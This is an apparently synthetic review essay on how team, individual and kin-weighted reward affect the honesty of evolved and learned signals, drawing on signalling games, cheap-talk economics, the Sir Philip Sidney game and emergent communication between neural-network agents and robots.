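# Team reward, individual reward and the honesty of learned communication between agents

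## Honest signals and the levels at which reward is assigned

In signalling, one agent, the sender, observes something and emits a signal, and another agent, the receiver, acts on it. Beecher (2021), in *Why Are No Animal Communication Systems Simple Languages?*, describes vervet monkeys that bark when they see a leopard, prompting the others to climb to branch tips where a leopard cannot safely follow. Robots can signal with lamps or radio, and software agents with strings of symbols. Often nobody designs the code. The signals mean nothing at first, and evolution or learning shapes both what the agents emit and how they respond. The resulting signals may carry useful information, deceive the receiver or be noise. The outcome depends largely on whether the success of the individual, the team or the whole population determines which behaviour survives. It also depends on whether the reward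 reflects the effect of a single message.

### The sender-receiver game

The standard model of signalling comes from the philosopher David Lewis. The sender sees which of several states the world is in, but can only respond by sending a signal. The receiver sees only the signal and chooses an act. The state and the act together determine a payoff for each of them, and the two payoffs may differ. In *Content in Simple Signalling Systems*, Shea, Godfrey-Smith and Cao (2017) describe the sender's rule as mapping states to signals and the receiver's as mapping signals to acts. Evolution, learning and deliberate choice can all change these rules, because in each of them the consequences of past behaviour affect later behaviour. The two rules form a Nash equilibrium when neither side could do better by changing its own rule alone.

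Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, gives about the smallest possible case. The state is A or B with equal probability, and both agents earn 1 if the receiver's act matches the state and 0 if not. Without a channel, the receiver guesses and each agent earns 0.5 on average. With two symbols, each can earn 1. Swapping the symbols gives a code that works equally well, so two pairs trained separately will often end up with incompatible codes. There is also an equilibrium, which economists call babbling, in which the sender's symbols are unrelated to the state and the receiver ignores them. Neither agent can raise its reward by changing strategy alone, because informative symbols don't help if the receiver ignores them, and the receiver gains nothing by responding to symbols that carry no information.

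Engineers who try to evolve communication among robots meet the same obstacle. The review *Language Evolution in Swarm Robotics* notes that a signal without a suitable response, or a response without the signal, may be useless or harmful, so selection easily discards either one before the other appears. Even agents with no conflict of interest may therefore never start to communicate.

### How reward changes behaviour

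In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that were rewarded. The agent is usually a neural network that assigns a probability to each available action, and sending a particular message counts as an action. *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (Lazaridou and Baroni, 2020) describes a typical set-up. A sender network receives two pictures, one of them marked, and emits a symbol. A receiver network gets the symbol and the same two pictures, unmarked, and must pick the one that was marked for the sender. If it succeeds, both networks get a reward, and a learning rule called REINFORCE adjusts their weights to make the actions they just took more probable. After many rounds, the receiver can use the symbols to identify the marked picture. In the representative studies the paper surveys,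 the agents share their reward, so this work mostly shows what happens when sender and receiver have no conflict.

Artificial evolution changes which individuals leave copies, not the individuals themselves. In the procedure described in *Evolution of Adaptive Behaviour in Robots by Means of Darwinian Selection* (Floreano and Keller, 2010), each robot has a genome, a string of characters that sets the connection strengths in its neural network. The first genomes are random, and so is the behaviour. The experimenters give every robot a fitness score for its performance on a task, pair the genomes of the best, add random mutations, and test the next generation. In one experiment, populations of 80 robots took fewer than 100 generations to evolve the ability to drive round a maze without collisions. The best robots drove with their better-equipped side in front, although the fitness score did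 not depend on direction, because robots that drove the other way hit more corners and left fewer copies.

Both procedures keep whatever scored well. Neither rewards truth in itself, so an honest signal survives only if honesty raises the score used for selection, directly or through its effects on others.

### Informative, honest and manipulative signals

A signal is informative if it reduces uncertainty about the state of the world. If four states are equally likely and a signal rules out all but one, it supplies two bits of information. This doesn't determine who gains from the signal or whether anyone uses it. In *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019) trained pairs of networks on small games and found that some senders' messages predicted their own next action but had no effect on the other agent.

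An honest signal tracks the state that the receiver takes it to indicate, so the receiver gains by acting on it. Whether a signal is honest therefore depends on the receiver's habits as well as the sender's. Suppose a robot lights its lamp only beside poison, in a swarm whose members approach lamps. The lamp misleads them, but it also predicts poison perfectly. Once the others have learned to steer away from lamps, they do just as well as they would with the opposite code, even though the sender has not changed its behavior. As Shea and colleagues point out, a signal carries the same information about the world whether the receiver responds with the best act or the worst. Once a receiver has learned to invert the signal, a sender that always lies is therefore as good a guide as one that never does.

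Honesty in this sense requires no intention and comes in degrees. Beecher agrees with the biologists Searcy and Nowicki that "reliable" is the better word, because partial reliability may be good enough and an observer can measure it.

Manipulation is information transfer or influence that benefits one party at the other's expense. In Beecher's account of the debate, the biologists Dawkins and Krebs treated it as the normal case. They argued that senders evolve to influence receivers for the sender's benefit, and that any benefit to the receiver is incidental. Their original version treated the receiver as passive, but later work added the receiver's ability to resist manipulation, which Beecher calls "sales resistance".

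A sender can also gain by withholding information. In one game that Shea and colleagues analyse, the receiver has a different best act in each of two states. That act pays the receiver 10 and the sender 2, while a third act pays the receiver 8 and the sender 10 in either state. The sender uses the same signal for both states, so the receiver can't tell them apart and chooses the third act. The philosopher Brian Skyrms calls this deception. Shea and colleagues disagree, and they seem to be right, because the receiver learns less than the sender could have told it but never acts as though a false state were true.

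Biologists also separate signals from cues. A signal evolved because of its effect on others, and their response to it evolved as well. A cue is something that others exploit although it did not evolve for that purpose. *The evolution of signaling and monitoring in plant–fungal networks* (Scott, Kiers and West, 2025) gives the example of mosquitoes following the carbon dioxide that mammals breathe out. The carbon dioxide is a cue because mammals did not evolve to breathe it out in order to attract mosquitoes.

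### One find of food, scored in different ways

A forager finds food. If it keeps quiet and eats alone, it gets a reward of 8. If it calls a second forager, the two can eat more before the food spoils, and each gets 5.

Under individual reward, the finder gets 8 for staying silent and 5 for calling, so learning or selection will favour silence. Team reward changes only how the foragers are scored, giving each the sum of the two payoffs. Silence now yields 8 + 0 = 8 and calling yields 5 + 5 = 10, so the same process favours calling. Scoring by the mean (4 against 5) gives the same result.

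Selection between whole populations makes another comparison. Let the foragers live in pairs, with each partner equally likely to make the next find. A forager's average payoff per find then depends on its own habit and its partner's:

| | Partner calls | Partner stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| Forager calls | 5 | 2.5 |
| Forager stays silent | 6.5 | 4 |

The 6.5, for instance, is the average of 8 from the forager's own finds and 5 from its partner's. If an experimenter compares entire populations and copies the better one, calling is selected, because a population of callers averages 5 and a silent population averages 4. If individuals compete inside one population, the relevant comparison is within each column, and silence scores higher in both, 6.5 to 5 and 4 to 2.5. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which silent foragers can take over a population of callers even though an all-calling population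 does better than an all-silent one.

Lying can benefit a finder more than silence only if its partner is about to arrive anyway and can be sent elsewhere. An individually rewarded finder would then gain 3 from a misleading call (8 instead of 5), while a team-rewarded finder would lose 2 (8 instead of 10). *Reimagining pheromone signalling in the model nematode Caenorhabditis elegans* describes a hypothetical counterpart, a pheromone that puts other worms into an arrested larval stage while food remains, leaving it for the sender.

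### Why lasting deception is hard

That gain of 3 lasts only while the partner goes where the call sends it, and a partner that learns or evolves on its own payoff will eventually stop following the call. Godfrey-Smith and Martínez (2013) note in *Communication and Common Interest* that common lying removes the reason to listen, and that there is no point in talking once no one listens.

Vieira and Fontanari (2025), in *When Less is More*, follow the process in a game of complete opposition. A sender sees a coin toss and reports it truthfully or falsely. The receiver believes the report or assumes the reverse. The sender wins if the receiver gets the coin wrong, and the receiver wins if it gets the coin right. Let x be the share of liars among senders and y the share of believers among receivers. In a very large population, apart from constants that set the speed,

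dx/dt ∝ x(1 − x)(2y − 1)

dy/dt ∝ −y(1 − y)(2x − 1)

Liars spread while more than half of the receivers believe the reports, and believers decline while more than half of the senders lie. Once most receivers disbelieve, telling the truth misleads more of them than lying does, so truth-tellers spread and belief eventually recovers. The shares of liars and believers cycle indefinitely around one half, a point at which a report carries no information about the coin.

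Finite populations behave differently in this model. Players in them change strategy only by copying one another, so a strategy that dies out by chance never returns. The population can get stuck with every sender lying and every receiver believing. Deception then lasts because no disbelieving receiver is left for the others to copy.

More often, a conflict of interest ends communication. Scott and colleagues modelled plants that could warn their neighbours of an insect attack. Honest warnings disappeared because they helped the sender's competitors. False alarms could spread at first because they made competitors waste resources on defence, but the competitors then evolved to ignore alarms, and false alarms lost their advantage. Communication can sometimes survive a conflict of interest, however. Godfrey-Smith and Martínez generated random sender-receiver games, 1,500 at each level of agreement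 between the two sides' preferences, and looked for equilibria in which the receiver's acts depended on the state. The proportion of games with such an equilibrium rose steadily with common interest, but a few had one even when the two sides ranked the acts in exactly opposite order. They do not claim that this happens in games where one side's gain is always the other's loss.

Deceptive signals can persist if signals are true often enough that receivers benefit from responding to them. How often that is depends on how harmful each mistake is. If failing to flee from a real predator is 100 times as harmful to an animal as fleeing, the animal should respond to any alarm with more than a one in a hundred chance of being true. *Proximate Factors Underpinning Receiver Responses to Deceptive False Alarm Calls* (Wheeler and Hammerschmidt, 2012) examines capuchin monkeys that give false predator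 alarms near contested food and grab it when others run. Listeners discount alarms during such competition, but when the same false alarms were played at other times, the monkeys reacted as often as they did to genuine ones.

Shea and colleagues analyse a mating game that settles into an equilibrium. High-quality males always give a costly display, low-quality males give it a third of the time, and females accept half of the males that display. Exactly half of the displays then come from high-quality males. Females gain nothing by accepting more or fewer of the displaying males, and low-quality males gain nothing by bluffing more or less often, so bluffing persists.

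### Whose payoff, how much credit, and who is listening

People who argue about reward and honesty tend to conflate three questions. One is whose payoff the sender's reward reflects, which is the difference between 8 against 5 and 10 against 8 in the food example.

Learning to signal also depends on how precisely credit reaches the message. If twenty foragers all receive the team's total, the effect of a call that adds 2 may be hidden by variation in what the other nineteen contribute. The reward then favours the call on average but teaches the caller very little. Working out what each agent contributed is the credit assignment problem. Cazenille, Toquebiau and colleagues (2025), in *Signalling and social learning in swarms of robots*, call an exact solution intractable in general because it means considering every subset of the group, and twenty robots already have more than a million subsets.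 The precision of credit is independent of whose payoff it measures. Exact credit values the call at +2 if it is measured on the team's payoff, but at −3 if it is measured on the caller's own, and the forager then learns to stop calling sooner than it would with less precise credit.

Finally, it matters whether the listener belongs to the team. Siberian jays live in groups that share a territory, and neighbours sometimes intrude and give the hawk alarm when there is no hawk, to get at the food. In *Who do you trust?*, Cunha and Griesser (2021) played recorded hawk alarms to breeding birds at a feeder. The birds left after 0.3 seconds on average when the caller was a former group member and after 9.2 seconds when it was a stranger. In a second experiment, they left no sooner for neighbours (about 20 seconds) than for strangers (about 15). Their distrust makes sense, since the researchers observed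 false alarms about every fifth day but a perched hawk only about once in eight and a half months. The deception persists anyway, perhaps because breeders accompanied by young birds flee from any hawk alarm. Cunha and Griesser suggest that these breeders do so because the young still have to learn what the call means.

### Four views

This section covers four competing views of how reward affects honesty. The first is that honesty comes from shared payoff, through either kinship or a common reward. It draws on Hamilton's rule, which states when natural selection favours helping a relative, and on the economics of cheap talk, meaning signals that carry no penalty, bind nobody and can't be checked. *Emergent Communication through Negotiation* (2018) reports that cheap talk helped learning agents negotiate when they were prosocial but not when they were self-interested. Defenders of individual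 reward reply that selfish agents can also be honest, if lying loses them more than it gains or if they will need the same listener again. A third group focuses on credit and would reward each message for the difference it makes. A fourth agrees that team reward can make teammates honest with each other but expects them to deceive outsiders instead, since a team that gains from misleading its rivals will reward its members for doing so.

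## The case that shared payoff keeps signals honest

On this view, a sender tells the truth to the extent that it gains when the receiver decides well. If the two gain and lose together, the sender has no motive to mislead. If their interests overlap only in part, it will pass on some of what it knows and be vague about the rest. Biologists arrived at this idea by studying relatives, and economists by studying advisers and managers. The two lines of work fit together because relatedness and a shared bonus each give one agent a stake in another's payoff. The argument assumes that a sender gives up nothing by sending a message, so it does not rely on costly signals, which can keep agents honest despite a conflict of interest.

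### Hamilton's rule

The biologist W. D. Hamilton published his rule in 1964. As Waibel, Floreano and Keller (2011), in *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism*, state it, a helpful behaviour spreads when

rb > c

where c is what the helper loses in fitness, b is what the recipient gains, and r is their relatedness, from 0 for strangers to 1 for clones.

In the food example, a finder that calls gets 5 instead of 8, so c = 3, and its partner gets 5 instead of nothing, so b = 5. Calling is worthwhile when 5r > 3, or r > 0.6. Clones should therefore call, but full siblings, with r = 0.5, should keep quiet because half of 5 is less than 3. If the partner is about to arrive anyway, the finder should be honest above the same threshold and lie below it, because the finder would again gain 3 and the partner would lose 5 from a misleading call.

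The table of average payoffs in pairs shows why the benefit counts only in proportion to r. A forager that habitually calls loses 1.5 per find and gives its partner 2.5, half of 3 and 5, because each forager makes half the finds. Suppose that the partner is a copy of the forager with probability r and otherwise a random member of the population. A caller is then more likely than a silent forager to have a caller as its partner, and the difference in probability is exactly r, however common callers are. Callers therefore gain an extra 2.5r from their partners and lose 1.5 by calling, so they do better than silent foragers when r exceeds 0.6. The foragers don't have to recognise their kin, as long as the benefits of calling go disproportionately to other callers.

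Hamilton's derivation assumed that selection is weak and that costs and benefits add up. The food game meets the second condition, since the cost of a call doesn't depend on the partner's habit. If calling brought a benefit only when both foragers did it, there would be no single b to put into the rule. In Waibel and colleagues' simulations of robots that could share food, altruism evolved whenever r exceeded c/b, even though many mutations had large effects, which violates the assumption of weak selection.

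### A biased adviser

Calling or staying silent is a yes-or-no choice, but many messages report a quantity, which the sender can misstate slightly. The standard analysis is *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982), whose model economists usually call the Crawford–Sobel game.

The sender sees a state t, which is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1, and sends a message. The receiver then chooses a number a as its action. In the simplest version, the receiver loses (a − t)² and the sender loses (a − t − g)², so the receiver wants the action to match the state and the sender wants it higher by g. Both know g. A 2025 lecture published by MIT OpenCourseWare gives the example of an adviser who always wants lower interest rates than the central bank does. They agree that a weaker economy calls for a larger cut but disagree about its size. The adviser plays down inflation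 rather than saying "I like low rates".

Complete honesty can't last in this game. If the receiver believed every report, a sender that saw t would report t + g and get exactly the action it wanted. The receiver would then have reason to stop taking reports literally.

The sender can still have reason to be honest if its messages are vaguer. Suppose g = 0.1, and the sender says "low" when the state is below 0.3 and "high" when it is above. The receiver responds with the average state in each range, 0.15 or 0.65. At exactly 0.3, the sender would like an action of 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both responses, so it is indifferent. Below 0.3 it prefers the response to "low", and above 0.3 it prefers the response to "high". A sender at 0.2 would still like to exaggerate slightly, to get 0.3 instead of 0.15. But it can only exaggerate by saying "high", and the response would then be 0.65, which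 is further from 0.3 than 0.15 is.

In every equilibrium of the game, the sender reveals only which of several intervals contains the state. The sender's preferred action rises with the state, so if it prefers the higher of two actions at one state, it also prefers that action at every higher state. The states that lead to the same action therefore form an interval. The number of intervals is limited because the receiver's responses to neighboring intervals must be at least g apart. At the border between two intervals, the receiver's ideal action t and the sender's ideal action t + g must both lie between those responses.

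Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, derives the widths. Let tₙ be the border between two neighbouring intervals. The receiver responds to each interval with its midpoint, and at the border the sender must be indifferent between the midpoints. Its ideal, tₙ + g, must therefore lie halfway between them:

tₙ + g = (tₙ₋₁ + 2tₙ + tₙ₊₁)/4

Rearranging gives

tₙ₊₁ − tₙ = (tₙ − tₙ₋₁) + 4g

so each interval is wider than the one below it by 4g. If the lowest has width x, then N intervals have a total width of Nx + 2N(N − 1)g, which must equal 1. Since x has to be positive, N intervals are possible only if

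2N(N − 1)g < 1

Once g reaches 0.25, even a two-interval equilibrium is impossible, and only babbling remains. The intervals widen towards the top because the sender has a motive to claim high states, so such claims have to be vaguer to be believable. Kono and Kandori (2021) found incorrect statements in the original proof that interval equilibria exist, and supplied a correct proof.

Sobel and Crawford also showed, under further assumptions, that before the sender sees the state, both sides prefer the equilibrium with the most intervals, and that the receiver does better in that equilibrium as the two sides' preferences get closer. The sender's bias also hurts the sender. With g = 0.1 and two intervals, it loses about 0.041 on average, but it would lose only 0.01 if it could commit to telling the truth. It can't commit, because once it has seen the state it has a reason to exaggerate, and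 the receiver knows that.

### What sharing the reward does

Suppose that the agents' own payoffs put their ideal actions d apart, with the receiver wanting t and the sender wanting t + d. Someone now trains each agent on a mixture, with weight 1 − w on its own payoff and w on the other's. The sender's ideal action falls to t + (1 − w)d and the receiver's rises to t + wd. The gap between them becomes

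g = (1 − w)d − wd = (1 − 2w)d

A weighted sum of two squared losses is another squared loss plus a constant, so the interval condition still applies with this smaller g. The results for d = 0.1 are below, and the last column shows how much the receiver's variance about the state falls when the agents use as many intervals as possible.

| Weight on the other's payoff (w) | Gap between ideal actions (g) | Most intervals possible | Variance removed |
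|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 2 | 63% |
| 0.25 | 0.05 | 3 | 81% |
| 0.45 | 0.01 | 7 | 96% |
| 0.5 | 0 | Full disclosure | 100% |

A weight of 0.5 is team reward, since each agent then receives the mean of the two payoffs. Team reward changes the receiver as well as the sender. The receiver now picks a compromise, t + 0.05, and each agent loses 0.0025. Under individual reward the receiver lost about 0.031 and the sender 0.041, so both gain from sharing payoffs.

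Relatedness works in the same way if relatives behave as though they weighted their own payoff by 1 and each other's by r. Dividing by 1 + r makes these weights sum to 1, with w = r/(1 + r), and the gap becomes d(1 − r)/(1 + r). For full siblings and d = 0.1, the gap is 0.033, which allows four intervals. The two scales also agree in the food example. Under the mixed reward, calling earns 5 and silence earns 8(1 − w), so calling earns more when w exceeds 0.375, which corresponds to r = 0.6.

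Most of the gain comes before the payoffs are fully merged, at least when the agents' disagreement is small. When it is large, a little sharing may achieve nothing. For example, with a disagreement of d = 0.4, the agents cannot communicate any information until the sharing weight w passes about 0.19.

Whether both agents share the payoff also matters a good deal. If only the sender's reward changes, the receiver still wants t and the gap is (1 − w)d. A sender trained on the mean of the two payoffs then has a gap of 0.05 with a selfish receiver, and the two can sustain at most three intervals. The sender still has a reason to exaggerate because it maximizes the pair's total while the receiver maximizes only its own payoff. Rewarding a robot for the team's success therefore doesn't by itself give it a reason to be frank with a teammate that pursues its own score.

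Full disclosure requires exactly equal weights only when the state can take any value, because the sender can then shade its report by as little as it likes. In an example of Wolitzky's, the state is 0, ¼, ½ or ¾, and the sender wants the action to be 3/16 higher than the receiver does. If the receiver believed its reports, a sender that saw 0 would claim ¼, because the resulting action would miss its ideal by 1/16, while telling the truth would miss it by 3/16. Once the difference between their preferred actions falls to 1/8, half the distance between states, the smallest possible lie overshoots the sender's ideal by as much as the truth falls short, so the sender gains nothing by lying. Reward sharing reduces the difference to 1/8 at w = 1/6. For agents with crude signals about a few situations, such as a lamp that is on or off, a modest overlap in payoffs may therefore be enough for complete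 honesty.

The interval counts also depend on having one quantity to report and a perfect channel. Wolitzky describes a seller with two goods whose values to the buyer are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1. The buyer will take at most one, and the seller wants a sale but doesn't care which good is sold. Telling the buyer which good is better raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3, and the buyer gains too. They disagree about whether to trade, but not about which good the buyer should take. Wolitzky doubts that this honesty is robust, because the seller is indifferent between the two reports and might choose one based on a slight private preference for selling one of the goods. A small stake in the buyer's payoff could make the seller honest again.

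An unreliable channel can help as well. *Noisy talk* (Blume, Board and Kawamura, 2007) recounts Roger Myerson's example of a carrier pigeon that arrives only half the time. The sender releases it in only one of two possible states, so if it arrives, the receiver knows the state. If it doesn't, the receiver can't tell whether it got lost or was never sent. In Myerson's game the two can communicate by pigeon but not by a reliable messenger, and both do better with the pigeon. For the Crawford–Sobel game, Blume and colleagues proved that a small enough rate of random error can improve the outcome at almost every level of bias. How much a sender can credibly reveal therefore depends on the channel as well as the payoffs.

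### Paying managers for the team's total

Crawford and Sobel take the rewards as given and study how much honesty they allow, whereas Groves (1973), in *Incentives in Teams*, asks how to choose rewards that make members report truthfully. His model is an organisation with a head and several divisions. Each division's manager privately observes local conditions and sends a message to the head, who then makes a decision that affects every division, such as how to divide a scarce resource. Managers who care only about their own division's profit may gain by lying.

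Suppose two divisions want the same machine. It is worth 6 to division A and 9 to division B, but only a division's own manager knows its figure, and the head of the organisation gives the machine to whichever division reports the higher value. A manager who keeps the division's own profit has a reason to inflate the figure, so A's manager might say 10. If both managers are instead paid a fixed fraction of the organisation's total, A's manager wants B to have the machine, because the total is 9 if B gets it and only 6 if A does. As long as B reports honestly, A's manager can report 6 without knowing B's figure, because that report wins the machine only when 6 is the higher value.

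Groves calls this the profit-sharing structure, a constant salary plus a positive fraction of the total. In theory any positive fraction works, since people in economic models pursue even the smallest gain, but Groves adds that one might expect a bigger share to motivate people more. Managers must receive this share instead of their own division's profit. If A's manager kept that profit and also received half the total, he or she would get 6 + 3 = 9 by winning the machine and 4.5 by losing it, and would again have an incentive to exaggerate.

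A drawback of profit-sharing is that everyone's pay falls when one manager performs badly. The head could instead pay each manager only for making the right choice. That would single out the manager at fault, but the head would have to know the right choice already, and the messages are meant to provide that information.

Under Groves's own solution, each manager keeps the division's profit and receives a payment equal to what the head expects all the other divisions to earn, based on the messages, minus a fixed charge. A's manager then compares 6 if A gets the machine with 9 if B gets it, just as under profit-sharing. But a manager's pay no longer depends on how well the others carry out their own decisions. It still depends on what they report, which Groves thinks is unavoidable.

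The theorem is that, under this payment rule, each manager does best by sending accurate information and making the right decisions if everyone else does the same, so the head doesn't need to check the messages. The result assumes that the divisions affect one another only through the head's decision, and that what one manager observes reveals nothing about conditions elsewhere. It also assumes that the head uses the messages to maximise the total. In the Crawford–Sobel game, a team-rewarded sender facing a selfish receiver has no assurance that the receiver will do this.

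Honesty is thus a best reply when the other agent is honest, but it may not be otherwise. Suppose the machine is worth only 5 to B but B's manager, by mistake or out of habit, reports 12. Under profit-sharing, if A's manager expected this, claiming 13 would serve the team. Under Groves's other rule, A's manager would stay honest because the rule bases the payment on B's reported 12, and the team would end up with 5 instead of 6. An agent that cares only about the team's payoff will lie to a teammate whenever the lie leads to a better decision.

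### How a shared code evolves

Groves's managers already have a language. Nowak, Plotkin and Krakauer (1999), in *The Evolutionary Language Game*, ask whether one can arise from nothing when speaker and listener benefit equally from being understood. Each individual has a table of probabilities pᵢⱼ of using signal j for object i, and another table of probabilities qⱼᵢ of taking signal j to mean object i. When two individuals meet, each speaks and each listens, and both receive

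F = ½ Σᵢ Σⱼ (pᵢⱼ q′ⱼᵢ + p′ᵢⱼ qⱼᵢ)

where the primes mark the other individual's tables. With five objects and five signals, F is at most 5, which requires a separate signal for each object.

They simulated populations of 100 that started with random tables. Individuals had offspring in proportion to their payoffs, and the young learned by sampling their parents' signals. The populations settled on a common code, often the perfect one, but some stopped at a payoff of 4 and a few at 3, with one signal standing for two or three objects. But when learners misheard one response in a hundred, every run reached the best code.

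In a comparison, the young copied random members of the previous generation, whatever their payoffs. A common code still emerged, but it was less accurate on average. Copying was therefore enough to make the population agree, and the shared payoff selected for accuracy.

*Why evolution does not always lead to an optimal proto-language* (Pawlowitsch, 2006) shows that the best code is not the only one that can resist invasion by rare mutants. Suppose speakers use one call for both leopards and snakes, listeners guess evenly between the two, and two other calls both mean "eagle". A speaker who started using one of the eagle calls for snakes would be misunderstood every time instead of half the time. A listener who started interpreting that call as "snake" would be wrong whenever others used it for eagles. Each change would help only if the other had already happened. According to *Evolutionary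 dynamics of hyperbolic language* (2023), such games still often end in a one-to-one code, especially when mutation and chance keep disturbing the population.

A code that works for its users may mean something different from what an observer supposes. Lazaridou and Baroni describe a follow-up to the picture-guessing game in which two networks with a shared reward had learned to pick out photographs of about 500 kinds of object. When the experimenters replaced the photographs with patches of random noise, the networks communicated almost as well. They had probably been using the symbols to compare superficial features of the two images, and the symbols had apparently never meant "dog" or "car". The sender was honest with the receiver, but an outsider who read the symbols as names of objects would have been wrong.

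### Stable codes and learned codes

Shared payoff permits honesty but doesn't guarantee it. Wolitzky notes that babbling is an equilibrium of every cheap-talk game, even when the two sides have identical interests. A list of equilibria doesn't show where agents that start from random behaviour will end up. Garrido-Merchán observes that reinforcement learning researchers mostly want to know whether training will produce a useful code at all.

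*The Algorithmic Advantage* (Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen, 2026) studies the Crawford–Sobel game with a sender that is a simple reinforcement learner. The sender estimates the reward from each message in each state, favours the messages with high estimates, and occasionally tries one at random. The receiver is much more sophisticated. It always has access to the sender's current strategy and chooses the best response to it.

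With identical interests, babbling is unstable if the receiver adapts quickly. Say the sender uses every message equally often in every state, so the receiver always chooses ½. By chance, the sender begins to use one message slightly more often when the state is 0.2. The receiver soon responds to that message with an action slightly closer to 0.2. The message now earns a higher reward at 0.2 and a lower one in states near 1, so the sender uses it more at 0.2 and less near 1. The receiver adjusts again after each change, which ties the message more closely to states near 0.2.

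Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations from each of two starting points, with 21 possible states. They scored the outcomes from 0, for no useful information, to 1, for full disclosure. Runs that began with babbling ended between 0.980 and 0.995. Runs that began with full disclosure ended between 0.985 and 0.997, so the learners abandoned a perfect code. Because the sender experiments, any message might be a random trial, so the receiver chooses an action closer to the middle than the message suggests. The sender, which wants the receiver to get it right, learns to exaggerate to compensate. The most extreme states then end up sharing messages. Even a sender whose payoff is identical to the receiver's can have a motive to overstate, though in this model the loss is at most 2% of the available benefit.

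The results with a biased sender fit less well with the view that shared payoff sets the limit. Calvano and colleagues prove that no code is stable under learning when the sender is biased, not even the interval codes. In their simulations, the sender used a single message for all states above a threshold. Below it, the sender revealed the state almost exactly but kept inflating its reports, the receiver kept adjusting, and the meanings of the messages cycled. Both sides did better than in the best equilibrium of the Crawford–Sobel game. The interval condition therefore limits how much a settled code can convey, but agents can exceed that limit if their code never settles.

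Both findings depend on the receiver keeping up with the sender. Calvano and colleagues show that the receiver need not know the sender's habits in advance, provided it learns faster than the sender. That is plausible when people take advice from an algorithm that updates slowly, but less plausible when two networks begin training together, because the receiver may learn to ignore the channel before the sender sends anything useful.

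## The case that individually rewarded agents can be honest

A common reward requires someone with the power to assign it, such as the head of the organisation in Groves's model. Two programs that bargain for a buyer and a seller have different owners, and neither owner has much reason to train its program on the other's profit. Defenders of individual reward say that such agents can still be honest, because other things besides a shared payoff can make lying leave the sender worse off. The signal may take a lot of resources to send, the receiver may be able to check it, or the sender may need the same receiver again.

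### A costly request for water

The best-known model of costly honest signalling is the Sir Philip Sidney game, which the biologist John Maynard Smith published in 1991. It is named after a sixteenth-century statesman who, lying wounded after a battle, gave his water to a comrade who needed it more. Bergstrom and Lachmann (1997), in *Signalling among relatives. I. Is costly signalling too costly?*, describe the game in general terms. A donor holds a resource, and a beneficiary can ask for it. Asking lowers the beneficiary's fitness by c, whether or not the donor gives. Giving lowers the donor's fitness by d. Receiving raises the beneficiary's fitness by a if it is needy and by a smaller amount, b, if it is healthy. Only the beneficiary knows whether it is needy or healthy. Each player's payoff is its own fitness plus r times the other's, where r is their relatedness.

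The donor wants to give to a needy beneficiary but not to a healthy one if ra > d > rb. A healthy beneficiary that asks and receives gains b, but it pays c and also loses rd, its stake in the donor's loss. It therefore has no reason to ask if

c ≥ b − rd

A needy one still asks as long as c is below a − rd.

Let d = 0.3, a = 0.8 and b = 0.25. Between siblings, with r = 0.5, a request must reduce the beneficiary's own fitness by at least 0.25 − 0.15 = 0.10 to deter the healthy, while the needy would accept a loss of up to 0.65. At r = 0.9 the minimum is 0.25 − 0.27 = −0.02, so a healthy beneficiary would leave the resource with the donor even if asking caused no loss of fitness. Maynard Smith told Web of Stories that he had not thought of this possibility until it emerged from the model.

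With these numbers, free requests are honest once r exceeds about 0.83, and below 0.375 the donor keeps the resource even when the recipient is needy. Making requests costly matters only between these two values. It helps only when interests already partly overlap, because an unrelated donor has no reason to give, however honest the request is.

An experiment with pairs of blue jays is consistent with this account. *Why not lie? Costly signals enforce honesty in an experimental signaling game* reports that birds with a common interest signalled honestly whatever the signal cost. When their interests conflicted, low-cost signals led to deception, but deception fell sharply as the cost rose.

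### When honesty costs more than it is worth

Bergstrom and Lachmann object that both parties may do better with no signals at all. Without signals, the donor in the sibling example does best to give if more than about 64% of beneficiaries are needy and to keep the resource otherwise. Their formulas give the following payoffs when a request costs the minimum of 0.10.

| Share needy | Beneficiary and donor, with signals | Beneficiary and donor, without signals | Donor's guess |
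|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.25 and 1.26 | 0.98 and 1.24 | Keep |
| 70% | 1.25 and 1.22 | 1.35 and 1.20 | Give |
| 90% | 1.25 and 1.17 | 1.35 and 1.20 | Give |

When 90% of beneficiaries are needy, signals save the donor from a wasteful gift one time in ten, but nine beneficiaries in ten lose 0.10 by asking. The loss needed to keep signals honest depends on how much a healthy beneficiary would gain by lying, not on how many beneficiaries are healthy, so a few potential liars can make honesty burdensome for everyone.

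Neither side can do better by abandoning signals on its own. A beneficiary that stops asking looks healthy and gets nothing, while a donor that ignores requests still bears its share of their cost. The problem is worse in a version of the game where both players' conditions vary continuously and evenly. Bergstrom and Lachmann found that in that version both do better without signals whenever r is below about 0.82, which covers most relatives.

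The costs are also hard to find in nature. Kevin Zollman, a game theorist, said in Quanta Magazine's *Hunger Game* (2013) that begging is easy for chicks and doesn't attract predators. Experiments had found this for most of the bird species studied.

### Partly honest requests

Zollman, Bergstrom and Simon Huttegger replied in 2013 that signals can remain partly honest even when sending them does the sender little harm. Kane and Zollman (2015), in *An Evolutionary Comparison of the Handicap Principle and Hybrid Equilibrium Theories*, explain how this works in the Sir Philip Sidney game. If only the needy ask, the donor should give to those who ask. But if asking does little harm, the healthy then gain by asking too, and once everyone asks, the donor should keep the resource. The two sides can balance when some healthy beneficiaries ask and the donor grants some requests, much as bluffing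 persists in the mating game that Shea and colleagues analysed.

Suppose that half of the siblings are needy and a request costs 0.05. Out of fourteen beneficiaries, all seven needy ones ask, and so do four of the seven healthy ones. Seven in eleven requests are then genuine, so the donor's expected benefit from giving equals the cost of giving, 0.3. The donor answers a fraction c/(b − rd) of requests, here 0.05/0.10, or half. A healthy beneficiary that asks loses 0.05 for an even chance of a net gain of 0.10, so it gains nothing by asking more or less often.

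Kane and Zollman compared how easily partial and full honesty evolve. They generated 1,000 random versions of a game with two signals, one that lowers the sender's payoff slightly and one that lowers it a lot. They started each game from many random populations and let strategies spread according to their payoffs. In the vast majority of games, partly honest use of the first signal was more likely to evolve than fully honest use of the second. The simulations left out mutation and chance.

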